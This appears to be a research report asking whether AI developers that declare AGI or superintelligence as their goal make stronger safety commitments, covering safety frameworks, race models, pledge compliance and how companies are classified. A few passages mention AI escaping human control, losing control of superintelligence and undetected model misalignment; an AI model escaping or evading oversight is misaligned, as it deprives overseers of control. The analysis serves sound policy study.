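# Do AI developers that declare AGI as their goal make stronger safety commitments?

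## What is being compared: AGI as a stated goal, and safety commitments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Some companies that train large AI models say that building AGI is their purpose. Others train similar models but either never use the term or reject the idea behind it. Since 2023, companies in both groups have signed public safety pledges and published policies on the risks they test for, and at least one has promised to stop work if it could not make a model safe enough. It is not obvious whether companies that declare AGI as their goal make stronger promises. A company that believes it is building the most consequential technology in history has more reason to be careful than one that believes it is building ordinary software, but it also has more reason to hurry.

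### The terms

Developers do not agree on what AGI means, and OpenAI has used more than one definition. Its Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of a third definition, in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet one of these definitions but not the others. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this is not general at all,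 because it takes humans as the measure and leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a percentage score for AGI, with a "well-educated adult" as the standard. The score covers ten abilities drawn from a psychological model of human mental abilities, each worth ten percentage points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

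In this report, an AGI declarer is a developer that has said, in its mission statement or founding documents or through its chief executive, that it is building AGI or superintelligence. Two declarers may have quite different machines in mind, but the dispute over definitions matters less than it might seem for comparing companies, because the category depends on the declaration.

Some developers now name superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, as their goal instead of AGI. A comparison that looked only for the term "AGI" would miss them. For example, *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sets out how the company is building "personal superintelligence" for billions of people.

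A frontier developer trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. The boundary moves, and companies can define it to suit themselves. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that those commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under the new wording, a company well behind the leaders could still have a model covered by the pledge.

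A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set danger level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, stated in advance, that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which users may bypass those filters, and security against theft of the model.

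Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. It based that judgment on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. They also show how much judgment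 goes into applying a threshold that is written as if it were a clear trigger.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out how close a model is to a threshold. These test whether the model could help with severe harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. For the weapons threshold, developers need to establish how much real help a novice would get. Testing safeguards is different. Anthropic attacks its own filters to see whether anyone could get past them, but a model with strong filters can still have very dangerous abilities.

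Finally, alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Anthropic's framework includes a plan to regularly assess Claude's tendencies, partly by examining the model's internal workings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on such work to argue that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

### Goal, danger, promise, performance

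A company can say that it is building AGI, say that AGI is dangerous, promise to address the danger, and keep that promise. None of these guarantees the next, though people often talk about a company that has done one as if it had done all four.

OpenAI's Charter puts a goal, a concern and a promise on one page. In it, OpenAI states its AGI goal, worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promises to stop competing with and start assisting another careful project that shares its values if that project comes close to AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In April 2026, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the AGI mission without that promise. In its place, Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other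 AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

Developers differ just as much in how far they acknowledge danger. Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence deserves to be taken very seriously, but he finds it surprising that talk among AI developers is "so filled with doom", and he looks for safety in spreading the technology widely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls a "haunting question" about whether to work in the field at all. He concluded that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, which gave him a reason to take part. Both men are trying to build extremely capable systems, so if their companies behave differently on safety, that ambition is a poor explanation. Their views of the danger are a more promising one.

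Safety commitments also differ in how binding they are. In its original framework, Anthropic pledged to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund note that a footnote always contained an exception, which in its later form let the company relax the pledge if a competitor raced ahead without equivalent protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The current framework separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a further set of public goals that the company says "are not hard commitments". A tally of which developers have safety frameworks would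 not show this change, because Anthropic had one both before and after it.

Some texts that sound like commitments are proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary under the same title, called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh on a document meant to open a discussion about shared standards, but he is right to the extent that a proposed rule does not yet bind anyone.

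To measure whether companies kept the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on what each had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did, and companies have decent reasons not to disclose security measures. The scores therefore measure demonstrated compliance, which is probably lower than actual compliance.

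Some promises are easier to check because they have a deadline. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal set in February 2026. By January 2027, the company aimed to find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bounty program combined. Anthropic marked the goal complete in October 2026. Because the company chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result, this evidence of follow-through is not independent.

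Developers can also take safety measures they have not promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had deleted its pledge to pause nine months earlier.

### Three possible answers

Developers that declare AGI as their goal may be more cautious than others, because people who expect to build something that powerful have thought about what could go wrong. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote the view that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". If this is right, we would expect these developers to sign pledges such as the Seoul commitments of May 2024 (British government,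 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) earlier and more often than comparable companies. We would also expect them to write more specific safety frameworks, disclose more tests, do more alignment research and, above all, sometimes give up money or time for safety when no law requires it.

Declaring AGI as a goal may instead go along with racing. A developer that believes AGI is near and will reshape the world has a lot to lose by coming second, and if it trusts itself more than its rivals, it can regard speed as a safety measure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and warns that AI could outrun human control. If so, developers that declare the goal would be more likely than similar companies without it to loosen their safety commitments as models approach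 the thresholds, release quickly when a rival does, and resist rules that would slow them down.

Signing a pledge is easy, so a company racing to build AGI might sign as many as a cautious one. Behavior under pressure is therefore better evidence of caution than the number of pledges signed or frameworks published, but even behavior can be read as support for either answer. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, Williams and Freund first reacted badly, fearing that the release of unacceptably risky models had become more likely. On reflection, they thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow.

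The remaining possibility is that declaring AGI as a goal predicts nothing about safety commitments once we account for other differences between companies. The six companies with the highest White House scores were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. *New Survey*, written by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues in 2023, named only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as having AGI as a stated goal. The ranking could arise because big companies near the frontier, with governments watching them, document more of what they do. That explanation fits at least as well as the idea that the goal brings good behavior. If it is the full explanation, declarers may still look better in raw comparisons, including gradings such as the AI Safety Index, which outside experts compile for the nonprofit Future of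 Life Institute. But the gap should shrink to nearly nothing between companies of similar size, country and closeness to the frontier.

The truth could also be mixed. Declarers might promise more and keep no more of what they promise.

### Why non-declarers matter, and how little thirty companies can show

Testing whether the goal affects safety commitments requires comparing companies that declare AGI as their goal with companies that don't. If every company in the first group had published a safety framework, that would not show the goal's effect without a count of how many other companies had published one too. Research in the field often blurs this distinction. Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts which safety practices "AGI labs" should adopt. They defined such labs mainly by their stated goal, but included Microsoft and Meta because the two did similar research. That was sensible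 for a survey about what developers of powerful models ought to do, but it groups the most useful comparison cases with the companies they should be compared with. The best test is a company that resembles OpenAI or Anthropic in most respects but does not have AGI as its stated goal. Failing that, a company that changes its stated goal can be compared before and after the change.

The small number of developers also limits the comparison. Fewer than thirty train large general-purpose models and have left enough of a public record to compare. Suppose there are 28, of which 14 declare AGI as their goal, and that 12 of these declarers (86%) have published a safety framework, compared with 7 of the 14 others (50%). Even if the goal made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten (by Fisher's exact test). It would take 13 of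 the 14 declarers to bring that probability down to about one in thirty, below the one in twenty that researchers customarily require. A difference of ten or twenty percentage points could not be distinguished from chance with so few developers.

Accounting for rival explanations leaves fewer companies in each comparison. Sorting 28 companies by just three yes-or-no features, such as whether they are American, whether they are at the frontier and whether their leaders call the technology dangerous, produces eight groups with an average of three or four members, and some will be empty. The companies also do not act independently. Many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund, and governments collect signatures from several companies at once. Twelve frameworks therefore represent fewer than twelve separate decisions, and the effective sample is smaller than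 the number of companies.

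## Why a stated AGI goal might lead to more caution, or to racing

There are few companies to compare, so any difference in safety commitments between developers that declare AGI as their goal and other developers is more convincing if the goal could plausibly cause it.

### Why worried people build AGI

Anthropic's founders worried about AI because they expected it to become very powerful. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the belief that AI's impact might rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and describes two resulting dangers. First, people may be unable to supervise systems more capable than themselves, just as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Second, rapid progress could upset economies and the balance of power between countries, which would make it harder to develop AI carefully. A company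 that expects progress to stall has little reason to worry about either danger.

The founders say they are building the technology they fear because cautious developers need to be at the frontier. They argue that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, they add, the proof will also have to come from large models. OpenAI had taken a similar position in its 2018 Charter, which holds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough and that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". It later added in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

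This argument supports both caution and speed. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic about what succeeding at AI safety would involve, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. Anthropic acknowledged this tension from the start and held back some of its work because of it. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, using it for safety research in the meantime. It also generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable.

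In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's founding argument, Matuschak objects that the argument leaves out incentives. He says the company's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and a company that claims it will resist needs to explain how. The objection is a good one, because the argument for building first gives a cautious company a reason to be at the frontier but no test for when its presence there does more harm than good.

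The goal might also encourage caution through hiring. Someone who worries about AGI has more reason to join a company that takes it seriously than one that dismisses it, and can press for precautions from inside. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* show that frontier companies employ many such people. But worried employees can also leave. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that in 2024 several prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from leading developers over concerns that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. If a company loses the cautious people it attracts, it may end up no more careful than its rivals.

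### A model of the race

The classic argument that the goal leads to racing comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

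A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival, so it doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0 and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

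In an example with two teams, enmity and maximum capability are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, either team can raise its chance of winning by about 0.01 by lowering its safety by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep lowering their safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain has also shrunk to 0.005. The race then ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to total safety.

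In general, when nobody knows any capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
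|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. So does a higher maximum capability, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not always. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones cut corners, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

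Surprisingly, in every row, the safest condition is for teams to know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. If each team knows only its own, a weak team has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. Which of these two situations is worse depends on the other numbers.

### How the goal changes the stakes

In this model, enmity is what a team loses if a rival succeeds in its place, divided by what it loses if there is a disaster instead of its own success. A company that expects AGI is likely to think both losses are large.

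Suppose that, for each of two teams, beating the rival is worth 50 and avoiding disaster is worth 100. Enmity, the ratio of the first value to the second, is then 0.5. With a maximum capability of 1 and no information, both teams choose total safety. If the value of beating the rival rises to 100, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%. If the value of avoiding disaster then rises to 200, the chance returns to zero. Believing in AGI could therefore make a company more reckless, more careful or neither, depending on which value grows faster.

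Beliefs about the likelihood of disaster matter too. In the original model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If both teams instead believe the chance is 80%, they settle on a safety level of 0.25 in the first example, rather than 0.5. A developer that dismisses the danger can therefore be careless even without a strong desire for the prize.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to recognize how strongly AGI tempts the people pursuing it. In April 2026 he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring (Euronews, 2026). In the race model, sharing lowers enmity. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns for a related reason, to avoid an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophic. *Safe Transformative AI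 via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model to a similar measure, in which companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

Governments can also be drawn into racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the United States and China both place enormous value on reaching superintelligence first, officials could accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of it because falling behind seems worse.

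### Objections and later models

The original model treats safety only as a handicap. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, pointed out that an AI may need to be safe in at least some respects to be useful. This is true of today's products, since customers don't want an AI that deletes their files. But customers may not demand protection against rare disasters, which are the main focus of safety frameworks. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

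Another disputed assumption is that a disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the harm falls on the unsafe developer. In its model, safety precautions reduce a developer's gains, while skipping them speeds up development but risks a setback that wipes out those gains. Fear of that setback gives a company a selfish reason to be careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion. Investors who face great uncertainty and heavy possible losses should normally wait. But if a catastrophe would hit every competitor no matter who caused it, a company faces the same loss whether it moves first or lets a rival do so, and the loss doesn't affect its choice. A company can therefore fear a catastrophe and still have no reason to slow down. Which conclusion applies depends on whether a company thinks its own restraint would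 make a disaster less likely. In the Armstrong model, restraint does reduce the risk, because the winner's precautions determine the outcome. The bleaker conclusion applies to a company that believes its rivals will build dangerous AI regardless.

The newest extension, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), uses illustrative numbers to model three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Both figures are assumptions taken from a published scenario, not estimates. Under a common rule that sets the best pace for the three companies jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. Gan calculates how strong the contest for commercial leadership must be to make companies race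 that fast, and finds that it explains about 65% of the difference in risk. The rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger it creates. If the chance of catastrophe when racing is 25% instead, the contest explains 44%.

In Gan's model, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less protection than it would from a common rule. A developer could therefore sincerely fear AGI yet keep racing while asking governments to restrain everyone.

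The later models also complicate the finding about information. In a 2026 model that Gan summarizes, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. Gan finds that if every company published its research findings at once, nobody could get ahead and the race would slow to the coordinated pace. Openness can therefore raise the risk when it only shows companies that a rival is close, but can lower it when it gives them everything the rival has.

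### Why the goal might predict nothing

These models concern what companies want and believe, but the public mostly sees what they announce. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements can still be informative. In its example, an employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and doesn't know whether an applicant has high or low ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability and the employer will learn nothing.

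Most AI developers want regulators and the public to think they are careful, whether or not they are, so their statements about safety are weak evidence of how careful they are. If investors and engineers reward ambition, declaring AGI as a goal is also weak evidence of a company's intentions. Safety claims made to recruits are more credible, because a company with no interest in safety gains little from hiring people who will complain that it neglects safety. A company short of talent might hire them anyway, though.

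Mission statements are also easy to revise. OpenAI changed its own six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured its business (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

A published policy looks more substantial than a mission statement, but it may have little effect on daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organizations adopt formal structures partly because society expects them, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources. When those structures conflict with efficient work, organizations "decouple" the two, keeping the structure on paper while the work goes on as before. For example, a no-smoking sign can protect a company against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Decoupling can happen even when a safety team writes a framework in good faith, if the people who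 set release dates pay little attention to it.

If this happens in AI, expectations would determine which companies publish frameworks, and declarers might publish more of them simply because people expect more from a company that says it is building AGI. Their frameworks would also tend to look alike, whatever the companies did in practice.

### What happened when chemical companies signed a pledge

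The chemical industry is a test case for whether companies that make voluntary promises behave better. Its American trade association created the Responsible Care program in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged every chemical company's reputation. Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

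King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's reported emissions of toxic chemicals by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the safest reading is that membership did not help.

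A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, supports that reading. Companies that join a program may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution, so they used conditions at a company's other plants to help separate the decision to join from each plant's own performance. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution relative to output, using the number of employees as a rough proxy for output. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants became 7–9% worse than comparable non-members' plants.

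AI developers also write their own policies and mostly judge their own compliance, so their pledges might also bring little improvement. Which companies joined may matter even more than the lack of improvement, because those with the worst records had the most to gain from signing. Similarly, developers that declare AGI as their goal might sign more pledges because their plans alarm people, not because they take greater care.

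King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry's program, which was backed by a government regulator and had a better record. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* likewise associates successful programs with outside pressure and third-party checks.

### Which commitments carry information

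Outsiders can learn something from a commitment if a careless company would be unwilling to make it, usually because it requires a sacrifice. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies these sacrifices by when they are made and whether they depend on later events. Quek writes about relations between states, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the same scheme to AI in 2023.

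Money already spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost. Ongoing verification is an installment cost, because the company pays for it later. Investment in interpretable models is a reducible cost, because the company pays up front but may recover some of the money. A public promise, such as a pause pledge, ties the company's hands, because the company bears a cost only if it breaks the promise. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were small, while the other kinds did so only when they were large.

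How strongly a promise binds a company depends on what the company would lose by breaking it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each withdrawn a prominent promise to stand aside or stop, and both continued to build frontier models. A promise with no outside enforcement may therefore constrain a company only weakly.

Giving up revenue is stronger evidence. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defenses, and published a 244-page account of the model's tests and risks. This is still ambiguous, because announcing that a model is too powerful to release also advertises its power. Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons is harder to explain as marketing.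 The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web. The refusal shows that Anthropic would risk revenue to keep a stated limit, though the limit concerned how a customer could use the model, not whether the model was safe to build.

The most informative commitments are harder on a careless company than on a careful one. A good example is giving outside testers deep access and the right to publish what they find, which risks exposing a company that ignores its own policies but poses little threat to one that follows them. Expense alone does not make a commitment informative, since a rich company can easily afford a long document or a large safety team.

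## Which developers say they are building AGI

Any company can easily say it is building AGI, and many use the term loosely, so a strict rule is needed to sort developers by their stated goal. Under the rule below, 13 of 26 developers declare AGI or superintelligence as their goal. Ten have had that goal since they started or soon after, and three established companies adopted it later. Four other developers, including Anthropic, are ambiguous. The remaining nine either never name AGI as their goal or reject it. Many of these placements are provisional, and a few companies could reasonably go in a different group.

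AGI was a fringe idea until companies such as OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, these companies first used it as shorthand for machines that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing. *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (Bloomberg Government, October 2025) calls it "a rallying cry for leading AI labs". Fortune (2026) reported that several companies worth more than $1 trillion combined say they are racing toward AGI, while some computer scientists avoid the term because they think nobody can define or measure it. Others suspect that companies like the term because its vagueness makes it easy to claim major progress.

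### The coding rule

A developer counts as declaring the goal if its mission statement, founding documents, stock market filings or chief executive names AGI or superintelligence as something it is trying to build. For large companies that train their general-purpose models in a separate laboratory or division, statements by that unit or its head also count.

A chief executive can have opinions about AGI without making it the company's purpose. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, for example, set off a public argument over the term in March 2026 with remarks on a podcast. Having "AGI" in a team's name also isn't enough to show that a company's goal is to build it, because the name may refer to a research area or a market.

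A developer counts as ambiguous if only part of the company has AGI as its goal or in its name, or if the company describes a similar system without using the term. The rule is based on what companies say, so it can't distinguish sincere declarations from those made because AGI is fashionable.

### Companies that started with the goal

OpenAI clearly declares AGI as its goal. In its Charter, it says it "will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", though it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. Its current mission statement would not be enough evidence alone, because a company could work to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" without building it. OpenAI cut its mission statement from several sentences to that single aim in 2024, according to *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026).

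Altman also measures OpenAI's products against the goal. *'It's missing something'* (2025) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he called it a "significant step on the path to AGI" but said it still lacked important abilities, such as learning continuously after launch. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for continuous learning.

According to Fortune (2025), Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 to build AGI, which he said might arrive as soon as 2025 or 2026. The company's best-known slogan is about understanding the universe, so whether it counts as declaring AGI its goal depends on Musk's own statements. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, left to start Safe Superintelligence. Siegler, a technology writer, jokes that Sutskever seems to have known that others were about to co-opt the term "superintelligence" and wanted to make his intentions clear.

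DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that AGI is the goal. In April 2023 his hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and it set up DeepSeek a month later, according to Fortune (2025). Liang explained the decision that May in a Chinese-language interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). He said DeepSeek's models had no direct connection to finance, and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next. In another Chinese interview, in July 2024, he said "Our destination is AGI" and called large language models a possible step on the way, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025).

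Liang has also put his own money behind the goal. He contributed RMB 20 billion of the RMB 50 billion that DeepSeek raised in May 2026, according to The Low Down, a newsletter that later published parts of a leaked transcript of his meeting with investors. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyzes the leaked minutes, reports that DeepSeek deliberately left many existing products unimproved and once considered closing its consumer services. These choices make Liang's declaration more credible than a mission statement would be, although he could also make a large profit on his investment. In the transcript, which he has not confirmed, he assures investors that selling access to DeepSeek's models could support a listed company if technical progress stopped.

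OpenAI's Charter pairs the goal of building AGI with a concern for safety, but DeepSeek's mission statement does not. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* notes that the statement mentions only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity" and leaves out safety and the stakes for humanity. The dangers of AGI also never came up in DeepSeek's four-hour investor meeting.

### Companies that took up the goal later

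Meta was a social media company for almost two decades before Zuckerberg committed it to "building full general intelligence". He presented this as a way to power Meta's next generation of products and services, so for Meta, unlike DeepSeek, AGI was a means to improve an existing business. Zuckerberg's stated goal is now superintelligence.

Microsoft adopted the goal in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to work toward "humanist superintelligence". An agreement with OpenAI had previously restricted how much computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, which Suleyman told Fortune (2025) was "a big limitation" for a company of its size. He defines humanist superintelligence as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities" that always work in the service of people. This definition doesn't specify how capable a system must be. It also assumes that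 the safety problem has a solution, since a system that turned against people would not qualify.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had earlier dismissed talk of an approaching AGI moment as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Siegler. Microsoft still counts as a declarer because Suleyman's division trains Microsoft's models, but it would not count under a rule that considered only the chief executive.

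Alibaba made a similar change in 2025, when its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the main aim of the company's AI work. He later spoke of superintelligence as the stage beyond AGI.

Some of these changes are in vocabulary. Fortune described Microsoft as the latest company to "rebrand" its advanced AI work as a drive toward superintelligence. Siegler observed that Altman used "superintelligence" more often when AGI became a source of tension with Microsoft, then returned to "AGI". This report counts a developer that switches between the two terms as declaring AGI as its goal throughout.

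### Google and its laboratory

DeepMind started in 2010 with what Google DeepMind calls "an interdisciplinary approach to building general AI systems". Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but DeepMind kept its own mission. Google's much older mission is to organize the world's information and make it accessible and useful. In an older statement reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, DeepMind promised to "solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity" and said it was working toward a general problem-solving system "known as artificial general intelligence".

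Google DeepMind's current mission, as stated in *Finding humour in AI*, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which no longer mentions AGI. Elsewhere, the lab writes that AI, "and ultimately" AGI, could drive one of the greatest transformations in history, but this is closer to a forecast than a goal.

Its leaders have been more open. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In a message to employees, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he said he had been working toward AGI "my whole life" and felt it was "close at hand".

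Pichai also used the term, calling Hassabis' work on shaping the future of AGI "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity". But shaping AGI could mean influencing how the world handles it, and most of Pichai's message concerned products and the reorganization, so it does little to show that Google as a whole now has AGI as its mission. Google DeepMind does count as a developer that declares the goal, because it began with that goal, its chair still holds it, and it trains Google's main models. That classification will be harder to defend if Kavukcuoglu doesn't name the goal himself.

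### Anthropic: the same machine by another name

Anthropic usually describes its mission as helping the world safely make the transition to transformative AI. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's legal purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining "advanced AI" for the long-term benefit of humanity. Neither term specifies how capable the AI would be.

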